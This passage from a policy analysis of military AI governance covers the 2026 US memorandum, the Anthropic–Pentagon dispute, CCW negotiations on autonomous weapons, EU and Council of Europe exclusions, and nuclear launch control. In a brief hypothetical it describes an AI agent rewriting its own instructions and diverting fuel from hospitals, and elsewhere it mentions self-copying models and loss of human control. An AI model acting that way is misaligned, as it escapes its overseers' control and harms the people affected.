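Observers disagree about the result. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Washington privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Rocco is more favourable in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and points to the planned update of Directive 3000.09. Which of them is right depends largely on whether that update makes the directive stricter, because a looser one would leave "controllable" without practical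 meaning.

Lawyers and journalists also differ on how the memorandum treats suppliers. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their technology. According to MeriTalk, agencies "may" end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's aims. Under MeriTalk's version, an agency could keep a supplier whose limits it considered sensible.

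Some military practice has continued as well. The US military confirmed that it used AI in the 2026 war against Iran and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Commanders evidently still see a need to give this assurance, though it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the decisions.

The allies have been steadier. Britain kept its 2022 principles and issued a directive in 2024 to put them into practice. NATO kept its six principles when it revised its strategy that year. But neither has faced the same test. No British minister has yet had to choose publicly between the directive and a weapon the armed forces urgently wanted.

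### Who should set the limits?

The best argument against relying on suppliers is that voters can remove a president who misuses force but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A company might also choose limits that suit its investors, or change them during a war.

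This argument is convincing about individual operations. If Anthropic could have blocked a strike because Amodei disapproved of it, the Pentagon would have had good reason to look for another supplier. But Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations, and its limits applied to categories of use that it had stated in advance. Such limits are like a truck manufacturer's maximum load, which does not interfere with military command. The comparison fits Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but it fits surveillance less well, because the company would object to that use even if Claude worked perfectly.

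The supply-chain risk designation may matter more than the contract. Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations told the D.C. Circuit that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that discovers its model sometimes picks the wrong target now has a reason to leave that warning out of its terms. The Pentagon could avoid this by buying from another company, as Lin said it was entitled to do.

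Thayer's argument also does not justify having no limits beyond existing law. Elected representatives could set such limits, but in the United States they have mostly left the matter to the executive. The EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, complained that Congress had left people's protection from surveillance to closed negotiations between the military and an AI company. Both sides of the lawsuit thus had allies who opposed settling the question in a private contract, but these allies disagreed about whether the officials who use the technology should also set the limits on its use.

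## What would binding rules add?

Binding rules would make limits on military AI harder to abandon. A minister can withdraw a policy quickly, whereas leaving a treaty or repealing a statute takes time and happens in public. But legal force doesn't make a vague rule clear or expose a rival who cheats. There is also no treaty on autonomous weapons yet. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave themselves until 2028 to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

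### Obligation, precision and delegation

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compared international agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is whether a rule is legally binding. Precision is how clearly the rule describes the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far states let third parties, such as courts or inspectors, interpret and apply it. Abbott and Snidal called an agreement soft if it was weak on any of the three, so even a treaty can be soft by their definition.

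| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Legal | High | High: international inspectors |
| Anti-personnel mine ban treaty, 1997 | Legal | High | Low: parties report on themselves and can request a fact-finding mission |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI, 1968 | Legal | Low | Very low |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | None | High | None |
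| Pentagon's principles, 2020 | None outside the Department | Low | None |

A precise rule without legal force can guide people better than a vague treaty. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", and governments have argued for more than 50 years about what that requires. The Missile Technology Control Regime is only an understanding among exporting states, but its strictest controls apply to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Officials can check an export application against those numbers.

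Suppose a treaty required "appropriate human control" over armed drones, while a voluntary guideline said that any drone out of contact for 20 minutes must fly home without firing. Engineers could build the guideline's rule into the drone, and testers could check it in a morning. Lawyers could defend almost any design as meeting the treaty's requirement. But a minister could raise the guideline's limit from 20 minutes to 200 without asking anyone. The United States did something similar in 2020 when it decided on its own to apply the missile regime's controls less strictly to slower drones.

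Abbott and Snidal thought states often had good reasons to choose softer agreements, which are easier to negotiate, require governments to give up less sovereignty and let them learn about an uncertain subject before committing themselves. Hard law is worthwhile mainly when states have a lot to gain from cooperation but are also strongly tempted to cheat. Military AI changes quickly, which favours flexible rules, but a state may gain a great deal by dropping its safeguards before its rivals do, which favours binding ones.

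### Speed, withdrawal and participation

States usually agree on non-binding texts faster. The United States gathered 58 endorsements for its Political Declaration in under two years, while the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. But the CCW's slowness comes more from its consensus rule than from the difficulty of writing law. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to write a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and 122 states signed it 14 months later. They did this by working outside the CCW and accepting that states that disagreed would not join.

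A treaty's withdrawal rules can keep a state bound when it is under the most pressure to leave. A state that leaves the mine ban must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The CCW requires a year's notice. The United States never joined the mine ban, so its limits on mines are voluntary, and successive presidents have changed them. President Obama restricted the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending such mines to Ukraine in 2024.

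Non-binding texts also tend to attract more of the states that matter most. Both the United States and China endorsed the REAIM text at The Hague, which required little of them. A treaty's drafters may have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. During the CCW's expert talks, Austria warned that accepting a "low-quality definition" for the sake of consensus could damage discussions for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group needed, and could achieve, both quality and consensus.

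### Why software is harder to verify than mines

A state that gives up 10,000 mines can let inspectors count them and watch engineers destroy them. It would need a factory, explosives and time to rebuild the stock. If a state instead promises that its 10,000 drones will never attack without an operator's approval, inspectors could test 50 and find that every one waits for approval. But a software update that night could remove the approval step from all 10,000.

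Inspectors would struggle even if they had the code. Engineers can't reliably predict what a machine-learning model will do by reading its parameters, and tests reveal only the faults that testers think to look for. Governments are also unlikely to hand over the code, which might show an enemy how to fool the weapon. When the CCW's experts finished their work in September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations.

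The mine ban also lacks routine inspections and relies on annual reports from its parties. But mines leave evidence in the ground and in the injuries they cause, so journalists and aid workers can often discover a violation. By contrast, the crater from a drone strike does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

Partial checks are possible. Designers could build a weapon whose firing circuit needs an outside signal, and inspectors could examine that hardware. Armed forces could also keep sealed logs for investigators to open after a disputed strike. Neither check is as good as counting mines, because another computer could send the signal and a government could refuse to release the log.

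### The elements of September 2026

The CCW's experts spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years writing "elements of an instrument", which they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a few days later at a preparatory meeting, of which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript, not an official record. He described five parts:

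- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- confirmation that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions and restrictions
- a requirement of control and human judgment, with measures to put it into effect
- steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on people being able to understand its use and expected effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

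The draft rules are most precise in defining the weapons they cover. The December 2025 rolling text of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) described weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to weaken or narrow this definition. Before the group adopted its report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded an understanding that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, and that the group had rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not escape the definition by selling a drone as remotely piloted if it also had a mode for attacking on its own.

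He also explained that the definition depends on who chooses the targets. It apparently excludes a weapon that operators send against a particular tank formation they have identified, but covers one that they tell to look for tanks in general and that decides which ones to attack.

The text on the human role uses both "control", the word supporters of meaningful human control wanted, and "judgment", the word the United States wanted. Italy noted that people may exercise both directly or indirectly. Cuba regretted that the text did not call for control to be "meaningful", and Türkiye said the text didn't require constant direct control or create any legal standard beyond existing law. A person who sets a weapon's limits six hours before it fires could probably satisfy this wording, much as they could satisfy the American wording.

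Delegations disagreed about how much the text prohibits. France thought it contained clear prohibitions alongside regulations. Brazil complained that late changes had weakened the prohibitions and left out the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba said the prohibitions on using such systems had been removed. The most likely explanation is that the remaining text mostly restates the law of war, which some governments regard as a prohibition and others as nothing new.

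Brazil also regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier draft. Reliability seems to have been dropped near the end, since Armenia was still welcoming the safeguards on it on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Reliable" and "traceable" are two of the five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, so on these points the text that may become a treaty is weaker than a voluntary US policy.

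The question of legal force affected the drafting. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language in a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other matters. In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken existing duties, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter for possible future negotiations. The final text uses "must" in several places, but Türkiye accepted the word only as a reminder of whatever obligations each state already had.

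The elements create no new obligations and give no outside body the power to apply them. India saw them as making the CCW's eleven guiding principles more concrete, and suggested that governments use the forum to discuss how they implement the elements and the principles at home. These discussions could make the text more useful before anyone decides on its legal force.

### The General Assembly vote

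In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The newspaper called this a General Assembly vote, but according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News, it took place in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Every UN member belongs to this committee, and its resolutions go to the full Assembly, usually for a second vote in December.

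The United States had voted for a resolution on the subject in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to four, according to Common Dreams. Both US policy and the texts had changed since then. The 2023 resolution affirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons. In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for negotiations.

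Support within the CCW was narrower. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign that favours a treaty. By August 2026 the campaign counted more than 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. This narrow majority was not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus.

### What the Review Conference decided

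The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and soon stalled, because Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end. No other state supported this demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Such disputes are common in the CCW. A year earlier, the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, Reaching Critical Will reported.

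Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The United States preferred to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

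The parties reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The mandate says "develop" because some had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open".

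The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked the experts only to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). They must now produce the instrument itself and recommend what legal form it should take. But they could spend two years improving the text and still fail to agree on its legal form, the question that divides them most. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

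### Where governments stood

Press reports named France and Germany among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for binding rules. Neither government made that demand in its statement to the preparatory meeting in September. France said it could accept negotiations but recognised that others might not. Germany said it looked forward to discussing a new mandate but mentioned neither negotiations nor legal force. The table shows what some of the main participants wanted at that meeting.

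| State | Next step | Should the instrument be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Negotiate a new protocol | Yes |
| Switzerland | Negotiate | Yes, perhaps with some political commitments alongside |
| France | Perhaps negotiate, if others agree | Not stated |
| Germany | Continue work on a "meaningful instrument" | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | Agree a mandate with broad support | Not stated |
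| China | Agree a mandate acceptable to all | Not stated |
| Singapore | More legal and technical work | Eventually, but not prematurely |
| India | More time for deliberation | Not stated |
| United States | Several years of work on how existing law applies | Not stated |
| Russia | Continue discussions | No new restrictions needed |

Some of these positions may have hardened by November. Shortly before the conference, the Scottish newspaper The National reported that the British government had declined to back a binding treaty. France and Germany may have moved towards supporting one, but their September statements don't establish that they did. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had also written a joint paper that set out several options, which suggests they were looking for a compromise.

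### The case for a treaty

Supporters want a treaty partly to settle questions that governments now answer separately. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would create common standards and a more durable framework.

A treaty could also add limits that the law of war does not contain. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict all others. The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the first ban would partly clarify that rule. The second would be new, because the law allows attacks on enemy soldiers and doesn't expressly forbid letting a machine choose which of them to kill.

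António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, considers letting machines decide to kill people a "moral red line". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued that machines cannot understand the value of a human life. This objection would remain even if autonomous weapons became more accurate than soldiers. No technical guideline can resolve it, so people who accept it have reason to want a ban.

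In their most practical argument, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged states to act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. A ban will cost an air force far more after it has bought 5,000 autonomous drones and retrained its pilots than before. The three groups wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, and so did the ICRC, according to Mother Jones (2026).

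Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, told NPR that criminals and other non-state groups could easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. A treaty could oblige governments to control exports, investigate brokers and prosecute users, though it would not persuade a criminal gang to stop. The mine ban already requires its parties to punish violations on their territory.

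### The case against

The United States has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that guidance would help armed forces comply with it. According to Stern, its delegation said in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour. In September 2026, the United States asked for more work on how existing rules apply and on when states should review weapons they have modified. It also wanted governments to share their practices voluntarily.

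That request is an admission that the law is unclear in places, but it doesn't follow that states need a treaty. A detailed manual could help a commander more than a short treaty article. UNIDIR has prepared a field manual that applies the law of war to realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions for lawyers to work through (UNODA (2026) lists an event about it). A manual is much less useful when governments understand the law but disagree about whether it should change, as they do over machines that target people.

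Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and believes autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. If such a weapon killed fewer civilians than the alternatives, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. But that possibility is a reason to test and regulate the weapons, and Russia presented no test results at the meeting to support its claim. The possibility is also a weak argument against banning systems with unpredictable effects, because nobody could know in advance that they would spare civilians.

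Singapore hopes for binding rules eventually but warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. Even if rivals joined, a government might doubt that they would comply. Suppose two countries promise not to let drones attack without approval, and one secretly breaks the promise. If its drones react in one second and the other country's take 20, the other country could lose the battle before it discovers the breach.

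Doubts about whether rivals would comply are the strongest objection to limits that would decide a battle, but a much weaker objection to rules that benefit a state whatever its rivals do. An army gains from testing its drones properly, keeping records and making sure the drones don't attack its own troops, even if the enemy does none of these things. These doubts are therefore a better reason to be careful with bans than to reject every binding rule.

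### What happened with mines and cluster munitions

Two earlier treaties provide evidence for both sides. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but would not ban anti-personnel ones, so Canada and its partners wrote a separate treaty that did. Ten years later, the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then led separate talks that produced a ban in May 2008, after about 15 months. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

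The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions still achieved a good deal. Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The bans also had some effect on countries that stayed out. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them, citing weak orders and the political climate. But governments outside the treaties could still ignore them in a major war. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying Ukrainian forces with cluster munitions in 2023.

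War has also led some members to leave treaties. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and said they needed every option for defending themselves. Ukraine could not leave the mine ban because it was already at war. It announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation instead, although the treaty does not provide for this.

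These withdrawals support the argument about rivals' compliance. The five governments left because they feared an enemy that had never accepted the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would face the same strain from the start, especially if Russian drones that choose their own targets appeared on the front line.

But because the obligation was legal, each government that withdrew had to announce its decision, defend it publicly and wait six months, which gave neighbours and aid organisations time to respond. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, as did about 160 other states. By contrast, Pentagon officials can waive a requirement for a particular AI project, and nobody outside the Pentagon may ever find out.

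Mines may be too favourable a precedent. They had maimed large numbers of civilians, which made the case for a ban easy to understand, and many generals thought they could manage without them. The major powers, however, expect autonomy to be central to future wars. Blinding laser weapons may be a closer parallel. The CCW banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all eventually accepted the ban, which shows that a consensus body can produce law that binds the great powers, but few armed forces had come to depend on those lasers.

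If the CCW fails again in 2028, supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly or to a conference of willing states. South Korea, South Africa, Russia and India oppose splitting the work between forums. A treaty among 100 states would probably be stricter than anything the CCW could produce, and its members could refuse to buy, sell or host the prohibited weapons. But at first it would do little to protect civilians from the armed forces most likely to use those weapons.

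### Putting the principles into a statute

A national parliament can bind its own armed forces without waiting for other countries. Few have done this for military AI, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee. The bill would require certain weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's five principles. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

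The bill defines the principles as those adopted in February 2020, "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The 2025 date fell before President Trump's second term, so the 2026 strategy could not weaken the legal standard. The defence secretary could still revise the principles by publishing the changes 30 days in advance, but weapons would also have to meet the old version. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the principles, because it may waive only requirements not set by statute.

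Turning the principles into law would not by itself make them precise. A requirement to use appropriate judgment is just as vague in a statute as in a memorandum. The bill tries to solve this by ordering CDAO to write "concrete, testable requirements" for each of the principles, and it adds several rules of its own:

- A weapon must complete its attack within a set time and area and against a set group of targets, or else stop until people have reassessed the situation.
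- An unmanned weapon that loses contact must not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for disabling all of a weapon's functions.
- Records of targeting data, the system's decision logic and operators' actions must be detailed enough for a later review.

The rule on disabling weapons is stricter than the "governable" principle, which does not require that a person can stop the system. The bill would also require a new review whenever changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets make it materially different from the version officials approved. The CCW's experts ran out of time to agree on such reviews.

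These requirements apply only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets or courses of action, so they might not cover a separate planning tool. But a list of prohibited uses covers all of the Department's AI. The Department could not use AI to remove people from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. It also could not use AI to track people in the United States with commercial data unless a court order or federal law authorised it. This second ban addresses much of what Anthropic had tried to prevent through its contract, and elected representatives would set the limit.

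The bill's drafting has weaknesses. It holds a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, but defines this person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. Taken literally, that could be a general thousands of kilometres away who has never seen the target. The bill allows testers to examine whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation, but doesn't require it. Many defences for ships and bases would also be exempt from the special reviews before development and fielding, unless they cover densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

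The Pentagon would largely continue to check itself. Three of its senior officials would have to approve a weapon before development and again before use, and the operational testing office would set standards and keep a central record of failures. In 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half, so Congress would have to fund it properly for it to do the extra work well. But congressional committees can demand classified test results and question the officials who approved a weapon, which gives them far better access to American software than foreign inspectors are ever likely to have.

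## Would binding rules cover the long-term risks?

Making the current proposals binding would address only some of the long-term risks. The instrument the CCW's parties plan to draft by 2028 concerns weapons that select and engage targets. It would help with loss of control over a weapon and, to some extent, with escalation, but would do little about competition between states, concentration of power or the gradual transfer of authority to machines. Europe's general AI laws largely exclude military uses. Human control of nuclear launch is the clearest limit governments have accepted, but it rests mostly on non-binding statements.

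### What a weapons treaty would leave out

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) revised its December 2025 draft before adopting it in September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript. The adopted text still covers only weapons that choose and attack targets, which excludes much of what armed forces do with AI.

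| System | Would the definition include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches for tanks and attacks them | Yes | It selects and engages targets itself |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve | No | A person intervenes before the attack |
| Software that plans a campaign and assigns units | Only if it also directs weapons that fire without approval | Planning alone engages no target |
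| An agent that breaks into foreign servers and disables them | Probably not | The CCW deals with conventional weapons |
| A more capable model still in training | No | It is not yet part of a weapon |

The experts also discussed narrowing the definition. Israel welcomed a proposal to add the words "with lethal force", according to another United Nations transcript. That addition would make it even harder to argue that the instrument covers an agent that attacks computers.

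Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military AI systems that they think need special oversight. Seven are command and control systems, including Maven and Israel's Lavender, and most of these would fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons if an officer approved each target. The protocol that Human Rights Watch and its partners want has a similar limit, so it could regulate drones very strictly without mentioning software used to recommend which town a general should attack.

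Drawing the line there is reasonable because governments have needed more than a decade to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and adding every planning tool would probably have prevented any agreement. But the line could also let manufacturers avoid the rules by adding a minor human step. For example, a drone that attacks on its own must meet the treaty's rules on testing, area and duration. If the manufacturer removes the autonomous mode and requires an operator to approve each attack by pressing a button within five seconds, the rules no longer apply because a person now intervenes, even though the operator may have no basis for refusing.

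The drafters could prevent this by counting an intervention only if the operator has enough time and information to refuse. Russia would probably object, since it told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves the "specific forms and methods" of human control.

### The draft and the five risks

The December draft is most useful against loss of control. It asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during an operation. The Pentagon's "governable" principle is less specific. The draft also asks states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself. This wording would allow a weapon that nobody can deactivate, provided it eventually shuts itself down. These measures apply only to weapons, so an AI agent managing an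 army's supplies would not violate them if it rewrote its own instructions and diverted fuel from hospitals.

The draft calls for states to limit a weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, which could help control escalation. A patrol robot limited to three engagements would have to stop after the third and wait for a person. This would work much like the circuit breakers that the Defense Innovation Board suggested in 2019. But the drafters wanted these limits so that users could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and they set no numbers. Even three engagements may be enough to start a war. The law of war also applies only once an armed conflict has begun, so it would not cover the period just before one, which is the most dangerous time on a tense border.

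A treaty could reduce competitive pressure if rivals joined it, because each would know that the other had accepted the same duty to test. The draft calls for testing that includes realistic simulations but, like the Pentagon's principles, sets no minimum for testing.

The CCW mostly does not cover concentration of power. The convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but its parties expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. A ruler who sent autonomous drones against protesters would violate human rights law but probably not a CCW protocol.

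A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would help here, even though it would be part of the law on armed conflict. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that armed forces' anti-personnel autonomous weapons might spread to law enforcement, and therefore proposed a ban on developing them as well as using them. If no army could lawfully develop these weapons, a ruler would be less likely to have them to use against a crowd. But the July 2026 draft lacked this ban. Even with it, ten loyal operators could fly remotely controlled drones, because a person would choose each target.

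The December draft also includes measures against automation bias and a call for human-machine interfaces that people can understand. These are sensible responses to the gradual transfer of authority to machines, but they apply only to autonomous weapons, where people have already handed over the choice of target. They would not cover targeting cells and planning staffs, whose officers are supposed to judge every recommendation themselves.

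### Exclusions in general AI law

The European Union's AI Act covers software in many fields, and its strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Article 2 excludes AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the risks do not come from weapons. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for excluding military AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the legislators considered public international law a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. Leaving AI to international law is reasonable for weapons but works less well for a planning tool, because the governments now writing international rules are concentrating on weapons. The law of war would still apply to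 any attack that followed the tool's advice, but no specific rule would require anyone to test the tool.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same scheduling software to an airline and an air force must comply with the Act. But if an air force buys a civilian product and uses it for combat, that use is exempt.

The Act may also help armed forces indirectly. Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". According to the preamble, these include models that copy themselves and problems in keeping a model under human control. A company that sells one model to both banks and defence ministries has to do this work for its civilian customers, and the ministries also benefit. They probably wouldn't benefit in this way from a model built only for them.

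The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a separate treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 states that matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. This wording comes almost directly from the organisation's 1949 founding statute, so the exclusion was not devised for AI. By contrast, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

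This difference matters for concentration of power. The convention requires its parties to take measures against using AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. If police used armed drones to close a parliament, that would not be national defence, and the government could not easily claim to be respecting democratic institutions. The convention therefore comes closer to covering this risk than the CCW draft does. But it has no court of its own, and a critical report from the other parties would be unlikely to deter a government willing to close its parliament.

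Activists raised these gaps at the CCW talks. According to UNODA, a side event on 1 September 2026 whose title included "Military AI Beyond Weapons" compared the EU's AI Act with South Korea's framework act on AI.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The United States has at least one binding rule that concerns more advanced AI directly. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describe its tasks. The committee must:

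- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), and for reducing their risks
- forecast the development of advanced models and of technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents
- analyse how these systems would affect military operations if the Pentagon connected them to its networks
- produce a strategy with ethical, policy and technical guardrails that maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse
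- assess what adversaries are doing, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop options for countering the threats

This mandate covers more of the long-term risks than any of the Pentagon's five principles. It applies to any advanced AI, not only weapons, and it requires officials to think about systems that do not exist yet. The committee could recommend limits on what an AI agent may access, or ask how a commander would regain control of one.

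However, Congress made the work compulsory and left the content to the Pentagon, much as it had done in 2018 with ethical policies for AI. The committee would fulfil its legal duty even if it recommended guardrails that were too weak, or wrote an excellent strategy that the defence secretary ignored.

The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before it reports. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its senior members will delegate the work to people with less authority, who may satisfy Congress's formal requirements but postpone the hardest disagreements.

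It is unclear whether the committee has met. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that it existed, but the Pentagon is not required to announce it. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. The committee will continue until 31 December 2027, 11 months after its report, and Basumallik and colleagues think Congress should use that time to press for the recommendations to be carried out.

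The choice of chairs creates a further problem. The deputy secretary of defence leads the committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and so helps to design the guardrails. The deputy secretary also receives the monthly reports on how fast priority AI projects are moving, and can waive the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. A deputy secretary who took the risks seriously could use these powers well, but the law doesn't provide an independent check on one who did not.

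Two other sections of the same act would help keep Congress informed. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. Section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing AI models, including their compliance with ethical principles. But the framework is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

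A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year and it is no longer in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. For example, an agent that 40 planners used to prepare nuclear war plans could be exempt from the compulsory assessment, even though a chatbot that helped 600 clerks with travel claims would have to be assessed.

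Congress may go further. The House's draft of the next defence authorisation act would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates uses of force involving "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones. That wording could cover decision-support systems, which the proposed treaty would omit. The Senate's draft is more detailed on autonomous weapons. Both drafts could change before the act becomes law.

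### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear launch is the only military use of AI on which several rival governments have accepted similar limits. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. Later texts repeated, narrowed or dropped this promise.

| Text | What it covers | Is it binding? |
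|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 version | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | No |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons | No |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions | It is law, but only as a statement of policy |
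| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems that use AI | No |

The United States put the 2022 promise into the first version of its Political Declaration but left it out of the revised version, which attracted many more endorsements. It is hard to say whether the deletion helped, because other wording changed too, and most of the states that later endorsed the declaration have no nuclear weapons.

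When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a notable step for China, which had joined few other commitments on military AI. But they made the commitment in a summit statement, which does not bind later governments in either country.

The Biden-Xi wording is also narrower than the 2022 promise because it omits "informing". Suppose warning software wrongly shows 40 missiles approaching, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the two leaders agreed, but this has not prevented a catastrophe. The 2022 promise would also have required human involvement in producing the warning, for instance by having officers check it against separate radar data.

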